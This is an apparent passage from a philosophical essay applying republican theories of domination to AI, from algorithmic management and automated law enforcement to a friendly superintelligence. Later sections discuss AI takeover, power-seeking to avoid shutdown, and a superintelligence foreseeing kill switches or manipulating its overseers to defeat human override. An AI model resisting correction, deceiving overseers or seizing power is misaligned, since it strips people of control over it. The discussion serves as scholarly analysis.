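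Ruth would probably get no compensation under a rule that pays people only for harm. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement for suing in tort, the branch of law that deals with private wrongs. They challenge the rule that people get nothing if negligence has only exposed them to a risk. By contrast, Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if liability requires harm, exposing people to risk in the statistical sense should be neither a tort nor a crime. Ruth's claim would be weaker than that of someone exposed to a risk, because her uncle was never going to use the order. Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to put a sum on what she had lost. The judge could still cancel the order, admit that the court had no right to make it, and find out whether anyone else in the files has a guardian they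 don't know about.

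## Whether AI systems or their makers can dominate

Ruth could complain about Walter because he was a person who knew what he could do to her and could have given up his power over her. Suppose the court had instead put a computer program in charge of her affairs, and it had left her alone for twenty years. She could still complain about the court. But it is less clear whether the program itself had power over her or was only a tool that gave power to someone else, such as the court's officials or the company that wrote it.

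### Laws, automatons and software bosses

Republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains an agent as something with a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Organised groups can be agents, so companies and governments can dominate people. Being dominated means having a master, so diseases and storms cannot dominate anyone, however much damage they do.

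Lovett's story about the slave law is an argument for this view. If the law itself dominated people, it would do so even if nobody in the country owned a slave. On his view, the law only makes domination possible, and the owners do the dominating. By the same reasoning, software that lets a landlord evict a tenant at the press of a button gives the landlord power without having any itself.

The political theorist Gwilym David Blunt describes a harder case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with Lovett's. A legislator creates a regime that oppresses one group in the name of another. Before he dies, he programs a set of automatons to enforce it, and nobody can reprogram them. The oppressed group seems to be dominated, but it is hard to say by whom. The legislator is dead, and the automatons are too simple to be agents. The privileged group did not write the laws and cannot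 control the automatons. If this is domination, the only remaining candidate for the dominator is the system itself. Blunt thinks that such a regime is conceivable but not practicable, at least in the near term.

A republican could reply that the automatons are like a disease that a man released before he died. He did his victims a terrible wrong, but they no longer have a master. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the victims escaped domination on the day he died, even though every rule and automaton remained in place.

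The automatons also differ from a kind master, who can choose whether to use his whip. They will do whatever their program requires, so they have no power to interfere at will. If their victims are unfree, it is not for the reason Pettit gives for the slave's unfreedom. A liberal can explain the victims' unfreedom more easily, because the automatons would certainly stop them from doing certain things.

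The encyclopedia's current entry gives a real example close to Blunt's. In some warehouses and delivery firms, software sets people's workloads and cuts their hours or dismisses them if they fall below standards it has generated. They usually have no way to contest this. The entry presents this as something like traditional mastery without an agent as master. But the firm's managers can presumably change the software's targets or switch it off, which nobody can do to Blunt's automatons. If so, the firm is the workers' master in Lovett's sense. So when a system is not an agent, we need to know who can alter it.

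### Patients and developers

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) argues that AI systems in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration create arbitrary power over citizens' basic liberties. People need these services to use their liberties. For example, someone who does not get medical treatment may be too ill to find a job. If a hospital relies on an AI system to decide who needs treatment, patients' prospects depend on the system and therefore on choices its developers made.

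The fuller account is in her dissertation. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, groups together the developers of a system and the organisations that deploy it. She gives three reasons why they dominate the people whom the system affects:

- They make the important decisions, such as whether to build the system and what it should do.
- The system is often opaque. If nobody can say how it reached a result, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad one.
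- Social structures, including the law and the economy, strengthen the developers and make it harder for other people to challenge them.

Making systems easier to explain would not be enough. Maas compares a developer who explains everything to a dictator who tells his subjects when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand him better, but they still can't make him serve their interests. Inviting patients to help design a system has the same weakness if the developer chooses whom to invite and whether to listen.

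The 2024 paper traces the problem mainly to limitations in the law. In the dissertation, Maas adds that the law favours a "freedom to innovate", under which people who object to a new product generally have to show that it breaks a rule or endangers someone. This is hard with AI because the harm may be unforeseen and regulation usually arrives after the product. Discrimination may also show up only in statistics about thousands of people, so no single patient can prove it happened to her. Maas welcomes the European Union's AI Act but thinks it leaves developers too much choice. Under the Act, developers are expected to involve outside stakeholders only "when relevant", and technical standards are left to private bodies that often use the industry's own employees.

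She proposes "participation teeth", legal powers that would let citizens make developers take account of citizens' views. The law would require each design team to include an independent person to advise on whom to consult and to check what the developers did with the answers. Developers would have to publish the advice they received and how they used it, and the people consulted could contest the result. The dissertation also explores cooperative and public ownership of AI, because a right to be consulted does little to change who owns the data and the computers.

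Many of Maas's examples involve harm that has already happened. One system consistently underestimated how much care black patients needed, and a Dutch system for childcare benefits was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as possible fraudsters. But she thinks domination extends to people whom no system has harmed. She asks whether she, as a Dutch citizen without children, could be under the power of the benefits system too, and answers that everyone in a modern digital society is dominated by "potential successful innovators", because anyone could be subject to the next unregulated product.

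Pettit would probably not go as far as Maas. He requires a power to be more or less ready for use, and a company that has not yet built its product lacks such a power, like the stranger who would become the boss only if she bought the firm. He could say that future products put people at risk and that existing developers already dominate some people. Maas's wider claim is closer to Gädeke's view that a society's structures can dominate people even when no particular person is in a position to interfere with them.

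Opacity also only partly supports Maas's case. It makes developers harder to hold to account, but it can also make the system harder for them to control. A developer who cannot predict how a change will affect a particular patient has little power to interfere with that patient at will. The patient may still have a strong complaint about carelessness, but that is quite different from a complaint about domination.

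It would help to separate the people Maas groups together and ask who could change a patient's result. A doctor might be able to override the system, a hospital manager might set the score a patient needs for treatment, and the developer might be able to change the scoring with an update. The developer has little power over patients if doctors can easily ignore the score, but a great deal if doctors have to follow it and only the developer can alter it, even if the scores have been fair so far.

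### Adverts, feeds and shopping assistants

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) makes a similar complaint about the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. Some of his examples involve influence that people actually used. In research that Facebook helped with, users who saw more positive or more negative posts began to post in the same spirit. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to aim political advertisements at voters in the United States and Britain. Before an important election in Turkey, the social media company X censored some posts because the country's leaders demanded it.

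In other examples, the power may never be used. Many Americans feared that China could make ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, promote or hide videos to harm them. Hamilton's argument does not depend on this having happened. He accepts that recent research has eased some fears about social media, but argues that the algorithms' potential to influence society compromises people's freedom "whether or not these algorithms actually radicalize users". This is Pettit's argument about the kind master, applied to a company.

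Hamilton also describes a man shopping for an engagement ring who uses a private browsing window so that ring advertisements won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behavior because of how the advertising system might respond. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master.

The comparison is weak by Hamilton's own standards. He follows Pettit in saying that unjust interference must be more or less intentional, which excludes his example of a passenger who unknowingly takes someone's favourite seat on the Metro. An advertisement that gives away a proposal seems just as accidental, since the advertiser doesn't know about the surprise. The TikTok example is stronger because people feared that someone would deliberately choose what millions of users saw.

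Hamilton sometimes writes that the algorithms themselves can interfere "with impunity and at will". If only agents can dominate, that description better fits the executives who can change the algorithms, or a government that can give those executives orders.

In response to the objection that anyone who dislikes a platform can leave it, Hamilton argues that avoiding targeted advertising altogether would mean giving up most of the internet, including services that people need for work. People who leave are also still governed by politicians and laws that other users' votes helped put in place.

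Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give more weight to being able to leave. They imagine an AI assistant that will not buy meat because its developers have ruled this out on ethical grounds. If this coerces anyone, they say, the main coercer is whoever set the rule, and the assistant is only the means. Whether the rule coerces the user depends on her alternatives. If she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, she is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, she may have no real alternative. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want to prevent monopolies and avoid having many AI systems that all follow the same rules.

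Their example is about a rule already in force, but the reasoning can extend to unused power. Suppose the assistant buys whatever its user asks for, but its maker could forbid meat in an update tonight. If the user could switch assistants in an afternoon, the maker has little power over what she eats. But if every shop in town took orders only through this assistant, a republican would say that she buys meat by the maker's permission, even if the maker has never refused anyone anything.

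### Replacing officials with rules

AI could also reduce the power people have over one another. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that republicans should often welcome systems that apply the law without an official's judgement, such as cameras that ticket drivers who run red lights. Human officials need discretion because laws don't apply themselves. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has to decide what counts as suspicious, and the authorities will often defer to her decision. Sparks and Jayaram think this leaves citizens partly under her power, even if they all had an equal say in making the law.

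They give three reasons why automation would help. An automated system has no will, so on Pettit's account it can't dominate anyone. It applies the same rule to everyone, which lets people plan their lives around it. It also has no moods, so nobody needs to please it. These reasons apply even when the alternative is an officer who never searches anyone without a good reason. Like the kind master, she could start abusing her power tomorrow, whereas a camera that records every car can't choose whom to record.

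One objection is that an automated system may only carry out the wishes of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that general rules laid down in advance are still better than a fresh decision in every case, but they accept that such rules are not enough. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, and customers have no say over the bankers and cannot contest the decisions, the algorithm just serves the bankers' interests. Automation reduces domination, they say, if the people's representatives or their delegates introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept. Hamilton thinks these conditions make their argument compatible with his, since the platforms he criticises do not meet them.

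The argument also needs a condition, which Sparks and Jayaram leave mostly implicit, about who can alter the system once it is running. Suppose a city keeps a list of cars that its traffic cameras ignore, such as ambulances. A clerk who can quietly edit the list can excuse her friends, so she has the kind of discretion that the cameras were meant to remove. She may have more power than any traffic officer had, because an officer could watch only one junction at a time and she can affect every camera in the city. A supplier who can change the software without telling anyone has this power too.

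A system that nobody could alter would be no better. Kolodny sees an advantage in laws inherited from earlier generations because the dead cannot be our superiors. Sparks and Jayaram extend this point to machines, which they say can't be our superiors either. But Blunt's legislator is also dead, and his automatons leave officials no discretion, which doesn't help the automatons' victims. The argument seems to require a system that citizens can change together, through a public procedure, but that no official or supplier can change alone.

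Sparks and Jayaram have their own doubt about automation. People can criticise a machine's decision, but it makes no sense to resent or blame the machine. An official who sends someone to prison has to face that person's anger, and knowing this may affect how she decides. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being able to judge the people who judge us may be part of living as equals. They accept that people could reasonably blame a highly advanced AI if it had something equivalent to a will. They set this possibility aside as remote from their concerns, but such an AI might also be able to dominate people, which would undermine their first reason for preferring machines.

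### What a system would need in order to dominate

Asking whether an AI system is an agent may be too simple. Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that agency has five dimensions, and that a system can have a lot of one and very little of another. The last column of the table lists how each dimension might contribute to domination. These entries are inferred from Pettit's definition and are not part of Dung's account.

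| Dimension | What it involves | Examples with at least a little of it | What it might contribute to domination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some outcomes and avoiding others | All living things, chess programs | Aims that could conflict with people's choices |
| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt, and learning from experience | Animals, AI systems that learn to play games | Interfering without anyone's instructions |
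| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Animals, some robots | Removing or replacing people's options directly |
| Planning | Learning to do things now for the sake of later results | Scrub jays, AI systems trained by rewards | Carrying out threats and getting round obstacles |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans, perhaps some intelligent animals | Deciding whether to interfere, and knowing that it can |

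Domination seems to depend most on the last of these. A chess program may aim to capture its opponent's queen, but it does not decide whether to spare the queen out of kindness. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether something less would be enough. He also assumes that a system could act for reasons without being conscious, which he admits is controversial. If he is right, an AI system could dominate people without feeling anything.

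This is a much higher standard than one Maas mentions in a footnote, where she says we can think of an algorithmic system as an agent because it changes depending on whom it interacts with. She usually treats talk of a dominating technology as shorthand for domination by the people behind it. Changing in response to different people isn't enough to make something capable of domination, since a lift also changes depending on who presses its buttons, and we don't think it dominates its passengers.

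A system may not need much efficacy to dominate people. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so a system that could deceive people might interfere with them using text alone. Dung, by contrast, says that language models that only produce text lack even minimal efficacy, because a human has to act on what they write. Some AI agents now run programs and use websites with little supervision, so they would score higher on autonomy and efficacy than the version of ChatGPT that Dung describes, which did nothing until prompted.

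Pettit also requires that a dominator know of its power. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, and a file on its computer contains a password that would let the agent cancel any of them. If the agent has never opened the file, it has the means to interfere with patients but doesn't know it, like the man whose solicitor's letter is still sealed. On Pettit's account, it does not yet dominate them, however sophisticated it is. Reading the password might not be enough, because the agent would also have to understand that the patients want their operations and that it could prevent them.

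In the meantime, the hospital's managers may know about the password. If they could tell the agent to cancel a patient's operation as punishment for complaining about the hospital, and nobody would hold them to account, then they dominate the patient through the agent, whether or not the agent has a will.

If the agent did meet all these conditions, the managers' ability to switch it off would not be enough to protect the patients from it. A plantation overseer can dominate the slaves even though the owner could dismiss him, because the slaves cannot dismiss him themselves. The patients could likewise be under the power of both the agent and the managers. They would need some control of their own, such as a right to have a doctor outside the hospital's management restore any operation the agent cancelled.

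## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would make humans unfree

A doctor who can restore a cancelled operation protects patients from a hospital's AI agent only if the agent can't overrule the doctor. Some researchers expect that people will one day build a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, and that nobody could overrule it. Many who worry about this hope to make the system friendly, so that it looks after people instead of harming them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a friendly superintelligence would still make humans unfree, for the same reason Pettit gives for why a kind master's slaves are unfree.

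### The pets of a kind owner

Sparrow starts from a remark that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970. Minsky said that once computers had taken control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Sparrow thinks that researchers who try to improve our luck have overlooked what is wrong with being a pet. His argument applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, and runs roughly as follows:

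1. A superintelligence could interfere in any human choice, and humans could not stop it.
2. If it were friendly, it would not interfere against human interests, but only because it did not want to.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices without having to respect their interests, even if it never wants to.
4. People whom another agent dominates are unfree.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would make humans unfree.

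On this view, humans would be like a dog that can go anywhere in the house for as long as its owner allows. The slaves in Pettit's examples are a closer comparison, because humans could go on running their own affairs without a superintelligence, just as slaves could without a master. A dog depends on its owner partly because of its own limitations, and would gain little from having to fend for itself.

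A friendly system might interfere with people only when this was good for them. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The system might also ask people what they wanted and then bring it about, so that humans made the decisions and the system only carried them out. Sparrow thinks this suggestion has some merit but is not enough. He says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must give citizens reasons they can accept, and citizens who reject those reasons must be able to stop the rulers, in the last resort by overthrowing them. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, even if it listened more patiently than any government has.

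The argument depends heavily on its first step, the assumption that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Sparrow calls this "an article of faith" in writing about superintelligence and adopts it without defending it. He also says he struggles to form an opinion about whether anyone will build such a system. He concludes only that if there is a real risk that AI research will produce a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop that research. He allows that people might sometimes do well to become an AI's pets, but he would regard this prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

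Sparrow adds that humans would fail Pettit's eyeball test. They could not look a superintelligence in the eye as an equal, and they would have a strong incentive to pander to it in case it turned against them. But they have this incentive only if it might turn against them or if it favours those who please it. So this part of the argument applies to a superintelligence that has merely been friendly so far, not to one that will stay friendly however people behave. Liberals can accept this argument, but it does not show that unused power makes anyone unfree.

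### An AI that never wants to interfere

Suppose designers could guarantee the system's friendliness, so that it would want to serve humanity from the moment they switched it on and would never want to change its goals. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he says the guarantee would not be enough, because the system could still harm us if it wanted to. He adds, however, that humans would keep their freedom if the system *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

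These two answers are hard to reconcile. Imagine two systems that each run a country's power stations. One will never want to cut off a city, and the other cannot want to. Sparrow judges the first system by what it could do if it wanted to, and it could cut off the city. But the second system controls the same switches, so it could also cut off the city if it wanted to. By this test, either both systems dominate the city or neither does.

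Sparrow could say that the test makes no sense for the second system, because there is no possible situation in which it has the wish. There are such situations for the first system, though none will ever arise. But it is unclear how anyone could guarantee what a superintelligence will always want, except by building it so that it can't want anything else. The first system may therefore also be unable to have the wish. The case of Dora, the employer who could not go through with sacking a clerk for her opinions, raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

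A better defence starts from Sparrow's doubt that a system with such limits would be an agent at all. If it is not an agent, it has no will, and the people subject to its power are not at anyone's mercy. They are more like people living below a dam, who could drown if it burst but do not depend on anyone's goodwill. That would explain why an inability to want harm preserves freedom while a mere guarantee against harm does not. It also implies, oddly, that designers would do most for human freedom by building something with less of a mind of its own. Sparrow accepts something close to this when he speaks of a "profound tension" between an AI's freedom and ours.

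Even then, the people in the city may not be free. Someone has to decide what counts as their interests before fixing the system's motives permanently. Sparrow warns that the system's fixed idea of our interests might differ from our own. People would then live under a decision that the designers had made years earlier and that nobody could correct. A republican would want the public to have made that decision and to be able to change it. But if people could change the system's motives, they could change them for the worse, so the system would no longer be unable to want harm.

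### Whether God would dominate people too

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) compares the decision to develop superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept the risk of a fatal crash because they will probably arrive safely. They would not board if the best possible outcome was a hijacking that everyone survived. So if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be bad, nobody needs to estimate how likely an unfriendly one is before deciding against development, unless the alternatives are worse.

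Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the AI. He does not assume that God exists, and needs only a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly superintelligence. It need never have intervened in the world, so long as it could. Each of Sparrow's points then seems to apply to God as well:

- God's goodness would not remove God's power, any more than friendliness removes an AI's.
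- God might consult people before acting, but they could not overthrow God.
- People could not look God in the eye as an equal.

Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one. He also cites Pettit's 1997 comment that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic Pettit recommended. Luck thinks this suggests that Pettit's intuitions may conflict with Sparrow's. That reads a lot into a passing remark. Pettit was worried that his proposals might demand too much of human beings, and he did not say that such creatures should rule over them.

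The comparison with God also bears on whether an AI with fixed motives would be an agent. A perfectly good being can't want to do anything immoral, yet philosophers who discuss such a being usually treat it as an agent. Luck adds that a person who is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun is still an agent. If he is right, a superintelligence could be unable to want harm and still have a will. Sparrow then could not appeal to a lack of agency to explain why this inability would leave people free.

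Some people will accept that God's existence would be unwelcome, since not everyone wants an all-powerful ruler, even a perfect one. Sparrow could also point out that nobody has to decide whether to create God. Someone can be glad that a wise and powerful being exists, if it does, and still think it reckless to build one. The philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks God's goodness follows from God's nature, and goodness that engineers build into an AI would be less reliable than that. These differences are good reasons to treat God and AI differently in practice. But they concern the risk that an AI will turn out badly, and Sparrow's argument is meant to hold even if the AI turns out well.

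### How much freedom people should want

Luck himself responds by denying that we should want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, grows decadent, and plans to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI is unable to act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI has that ability and stops the attack.

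Luck thinks that the future in which the AI stops the attack is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want optimal freedom instead of maximal freedom. Optimal freedom is as much freedom as people can have while something retains the power to stop them when that is right. The AI would have to weigh the lost freedom each time it considered intervening. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. He also cites Gheaus's argument that children are better off with parents who have some dominating power over them, though he does not claim that adults need a guardian as children do.

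Luck agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would reduce human freedom, but disagrees about how bad this would be. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* suggests that machines that behave better than people do might discourage us from favouring our own tribes, and that losing the freedom to behave badly is not always bad.

Pettit could reply that Luck misdescribes the loss. Attacking peaceful aliens is not one of the basic liberties, so a law against it need not make anyone less free, provided the people control the law. Humanity could instruct its AI in advance to stop such attacks, as Andrea gave Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard. The AI would then be carrying out humanity's own instructions.

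This reply works if humanity later comes to its senses, but in Luck's story humanity never does. Andrea can get her keys back on twenty-four hours' notice, but if humanity could cancel its instructions on a year's notice, it would cancel them and launch the attack a year later. A check that protects the aliens from a permanently corrupted humanity must be one humanity can't remove, and such a check is a master in Pettit's sense. So Luck's example does show that domination could sometimes be worth the loss of freedom.

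Luck's alien example shows less about the kind of superintelligence Sparrow has in mind, because an AI that could only disable warships would be enough to save the aliens, and would leave people in charge of their schools, farms and marriages. Luck also stipulates that the AI interferes only when this is right. Few people would object to a ruler they knew would never make a mistake, but in practice they would have to trust a system whose judgement they could not check. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

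He also asks whether we should hope that no advanced and benevolent aliens exist, since they could interfere with us if they chose. Pettit can answer that aliens who have never heard of us, or who would need centuries to get here, do not have a power over us that is ready for use. Pettit can't say the same of a superintelligence on Earth, which would have that power if it were in charge of the world's computers.

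### An override that nobody could use

A legal right to overrule a superintelligence might let people keep its benefits without being dominated by it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) examines one such proposal, in which a superintelligence has a narrow public job, such as checking that countries keep their treaties. Its authority lapses unless people renew it, and human institutions may suspend, replace or abolish it. Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the proposal does not fail merely because the system is hostile.

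Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, argues that theories of government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Legislators understand enough economics to notice when a central bank is failing, and can then change its instructions or leaders. If they could no longer tell whether it was failing, their powers over it would be mostly formal. Rost concludes that a formal override does not prevent domination if people cannot use it in practice.

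Suppose nine people can suspend the superintelligence by majority vote. One proposes doing so, and the system tells them that a suspension would cause a famine. Neither they nor anyone they might ask can tell whether this is true. They can still vote, but their votes will depend on what the system says. On Pettit's definition, the system would interfere with their choice if it misrepresented the consequences. Even if it always tells them the truth, they depend on its honesty, much as the slaves of a kind master depend on his kindness.

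Rost adds that if people can't evaluate a superintelligence's work, they lose three checks on it at once, because they would have to evaluate that work to understand its reasons, question its conduct or decide whether to punish it. The checks on a central bank can fail separately. A bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a parliament that can replace its governor.

A system might let people correct it or switch it off, which AI researchers call corrigibility. Rost compares this to the Roman office of dictator, which the Senate could grant in an emergency for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he had not. A superintelligence might step down because it valued human trust, but a republican would say that people would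 then control it only with its permission. If some physical barrier forced it to step down, it would not be as powerful as Sparrow assumes. Rost says nobody has demonstrated a barrier that would work against a system this capable.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, raises the same worry more briefly. It describes a "kill switch" as a comfort "only while machines remain fallible", because a true superintelligence might foresee any attempt to use the switch, or might manipulate the people in charge of it.

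These arguments sometimes conflate intelligence with power, but people often control those who understand more than they do. A patient can dismiss a brilliant surgeon without knowing any anatomy, and a parliament can dismiss a brilliant general so long as the soldiers obey parliament. A superintelligence that could only answer questions about chemistry, and could neither deceive anyone nor reach any other machine, would have little power over people. A superintelligence's power depends on whether its abilities would let it defeat the checks on it, and Rost's example mostly assumes that they would. To the objection that his result was predetermined, he replies that his framework yields varied verdicts on existing institutions. That is a fair defence of the framework as a whole, but the verdict on non-domination was hardly in doubt, because he applied a theory that requires a check to a system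 he had defined as too capable for people to check.

He allows that several superintelligent systems with different aims might restrain one another, which could change his conclusions. Humans would then be like a small country among great powers, safe as long as those powers did not combine against it. By Lovett and Pettit's test, the systems as a group would dominate humans if they knew they could easily coordinate, even if they never wished to.

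Nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about whether anyone will. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median estimate was an even chance that machines would broadly match human abilities by 2047. Rost grants that such forecasts are very uncertain and do not show that a superintelligence will ever exist. Even if machines did match human abilities, people might still be able to overrule them, so the first step of Sparrow's argument would still need support.

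### Takeover and domination

Most writing about AI and power concerns systems that seize control, not systems that could seize it and don't. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what people would actually lose in a takeover. He distinguishes three losses:

- Domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over humans.
- Incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves.
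- Disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes.

Bales includes the word "illegitimate" because power over someone need not disempower them. A good basketball coach decides who plays and how the team trains, but with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales follows Pettit in saying that the "mere ability" to control people is enough for domination, and he thinks that sufficiently capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would plausibly dominate humans even if they never exerted control. This is not certain, because some AI systems might set up institutions to protect humans from the others.

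He regards the case for unexercised domination as relatively clear, given his assumptions about how powerful AI will become, and spends the rest of the paper on what he calls active domination. He takes no position on whether Sparrow is right to want to avoid unexercised domination. He tells readers who doubt that unused power disempowers anyone to ignore his discussion of domination and focus on the other two losses.

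Active domination is a separate question. Bales says that an AI system might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. A weak system couldn't get this power, and a very strong one would hardly need it, because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from people. Bales therefore thinks that the argument depends on systems in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to have some reason to. He adds that even for these systems, trading with people might take fewer resources than using force.

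On Bales's argument, a very strong system has less reason to control people because it needs less from them, so it is less likely to interfere with them. A republican would object that it is still able to interfere, and that people have even less chance of resisting it. Sparrow's friendly superintelligence would probably be a system of this kind, and on Sparrow's argument its strength makes people unfree.

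Bales also identifies a gap in a simple argument for expecting human disempowerment. Some researchers argue that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, but this reasoning concerns power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. When a scientist cures cancer, for example, both she and her patients gain power-to. Only power-over requires someone who is subject to it. To show that capable AI systems would dominate people, one has to explain how their general abilities would give them power over someone.

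Under Bales's definition, whether a benevolent superintelligence dominates humans depends on what makes power "illegitimate". Bales mostly stays neutral about this, but he mentions a view on which power over people is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit. A superintelligence that ran human affairs for humans' sake would then not dominate them. He also suggests that power may be illegitimate if its holder could use it against people's interests. On that view, which is close to Pettit's, the same superintelligence would dominate them. So two people could accept Bales's definition and still disagree about Sparrow's case.

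A separate complaint is that a benevolent superintelligence could disenfranchise humans. Bales imagines AI systems that leave humanity in control of most of the Earth's resources and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans might flourish, and the systems might never interfere with them, but humans would have no say in most of what happened. Bales thinks that whether this counts as disempowerment depends partly on whether it is undesirable. People who never hoped to govern the galaxy might not feel they had lost much.

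### What each view says about a friendly superintelligence

Writers on domination usually test their theories on a few familiar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists slaves, the subjects of tyrants, and women in patriarchal societies, and says that some people reject any theory that can't explain why these are cases of domination. In all three, humans hold the power, they often use it, and laws or customs support them. A superintelligence that never used its power would have none of these features, so theories that agree about slavery may disagree about the superintelligence.

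Suppose a superintelligence runs the world's ports, hospitals and power stations, and does what elected governments ask. It has the power to stop anyone from doing almost anything, and nobody could prevent it from using that power, but it is certain never to use it.

Pettit's view supports Sparrow's conclusion, provided the system is an agent and knows what it can do. The governments give the orders but cannot enforce them. Because domination comes in degrees, a system that ran only the ports would dominate people less than one that ran everything. A republican therefore has a reason to limit what such systems control, even if nobody can persuade the world to do without them.

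Carter and Kramer would say that the system does not reduce anyone's freedom, and that if it also prevents a great deal of crime and oppression, people are freer than they have ever been.

The liberals' answer changes quickly if the system is less than certain to behave. Suppose that, without a superintelligence, other people would prevent 5% of the combinations of actions that someone might attempt in any year. With it, the figure falls to 1%. But each year there is one chance in a thousand that the system takes control of everything for good and prevents all of them. In year *n*, the expected share that someone would prevent is:

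(1 − 0.999ⁿ) × 100% + 0.999ⁿ × 1%

This comes to about 1.1% in the first year, passes 5% in the forty-second and is above 10% by the hundredth. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If a takeover would be permanent, even a small yearly chance of one eventually outweighs the freedom people gain, as long as that chance stays constant. So a liberal may oppose building a superintelligence almost as firmly as Sparrow does. Unlike Sparrow, though, she would drop her objection if someone proved that the system was safe.

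Friedman would find no domination, because the system neither interferes nor tries to. Kittay would find none either, as long as the system does not damage people's interests. The answer is less settled on Gädeke's account. While the system depends on laws that give it authority and on engineers who keep it running, its power rests on human practices, much as a husband's does under patriarchal law. Once it can maintain itself without anyone's cooperation, it resembles the deity or alien that she leaves aside. It would be strange if people escaped domination once the system stopped depending on them, so anyone extending her account to machines would have to say more about power that needs no social support.

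Kolodny's complaint is about natural persons standing above other natural persons, and a machine is not a natural person. In *Replies*, Kolodny says that the natural remedy for some social inequalities is to change a society's material and symbolic frameworks so that they give nobody more power, authority or unmerited regard than anyone else. A superintelligence that treated all humans alike could satisfy this condition, even though it could overrule them all.

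Yet Sparrow's talk of pets sounds very much like a complaint about inferiority. He says that freedom requires a certain kind of equality, and that we could not be a superintelligence's equals. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak making the same comparison, saying that we want to be "the family pet". If Kolodny extended his account to artificial persons, he would ask whether the system used or welcomed its power, and whether people submitted to it. Someone who felt grateful every day that the system left her alone might then be its inferior, while a neighbour who never thought about it might not be.

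The table compares these answers with those for two variations of the case. In one, the system has a small chance of taking control. In the other, it will certainly obey a single owner, who could turn it against anyone but certainly never will. The entries apply each account to cases that its author did not discuss.

| Account | Certain never to interfere | Small chance of taking control | Obeys an owner who will never misuse it |
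| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pettit | Humans are unfree | Humans are unfree, and also at risk | Everyone else is unfree, with the owner as master |
| Carter and Kramer | No loss of freedom | Less free in this respect, in proportion to the chance | No loss of freedom |
| Friedman | No domination | None until it interferes or tries to | No domination |
| Gädeke | Domination only if social practices support its power | The same | Domination if social practices support the owner's power |
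| Kolodny | No inferiority to a machine | The same | Others may be the owner's inferiors |

Pettit, Gädeke and Kolodny come closest to agreeing in the last column, because it puts a human back in charge. Making a superintelligence perfectly obedient would remove the danger that it might act on its own wishes, but it would also give its owner more power over other people than any slaveholder ever had. If the owner took pride in that power, or other people feared it, Kolodny could object to the owner's position even though he had no complaint about the machine.
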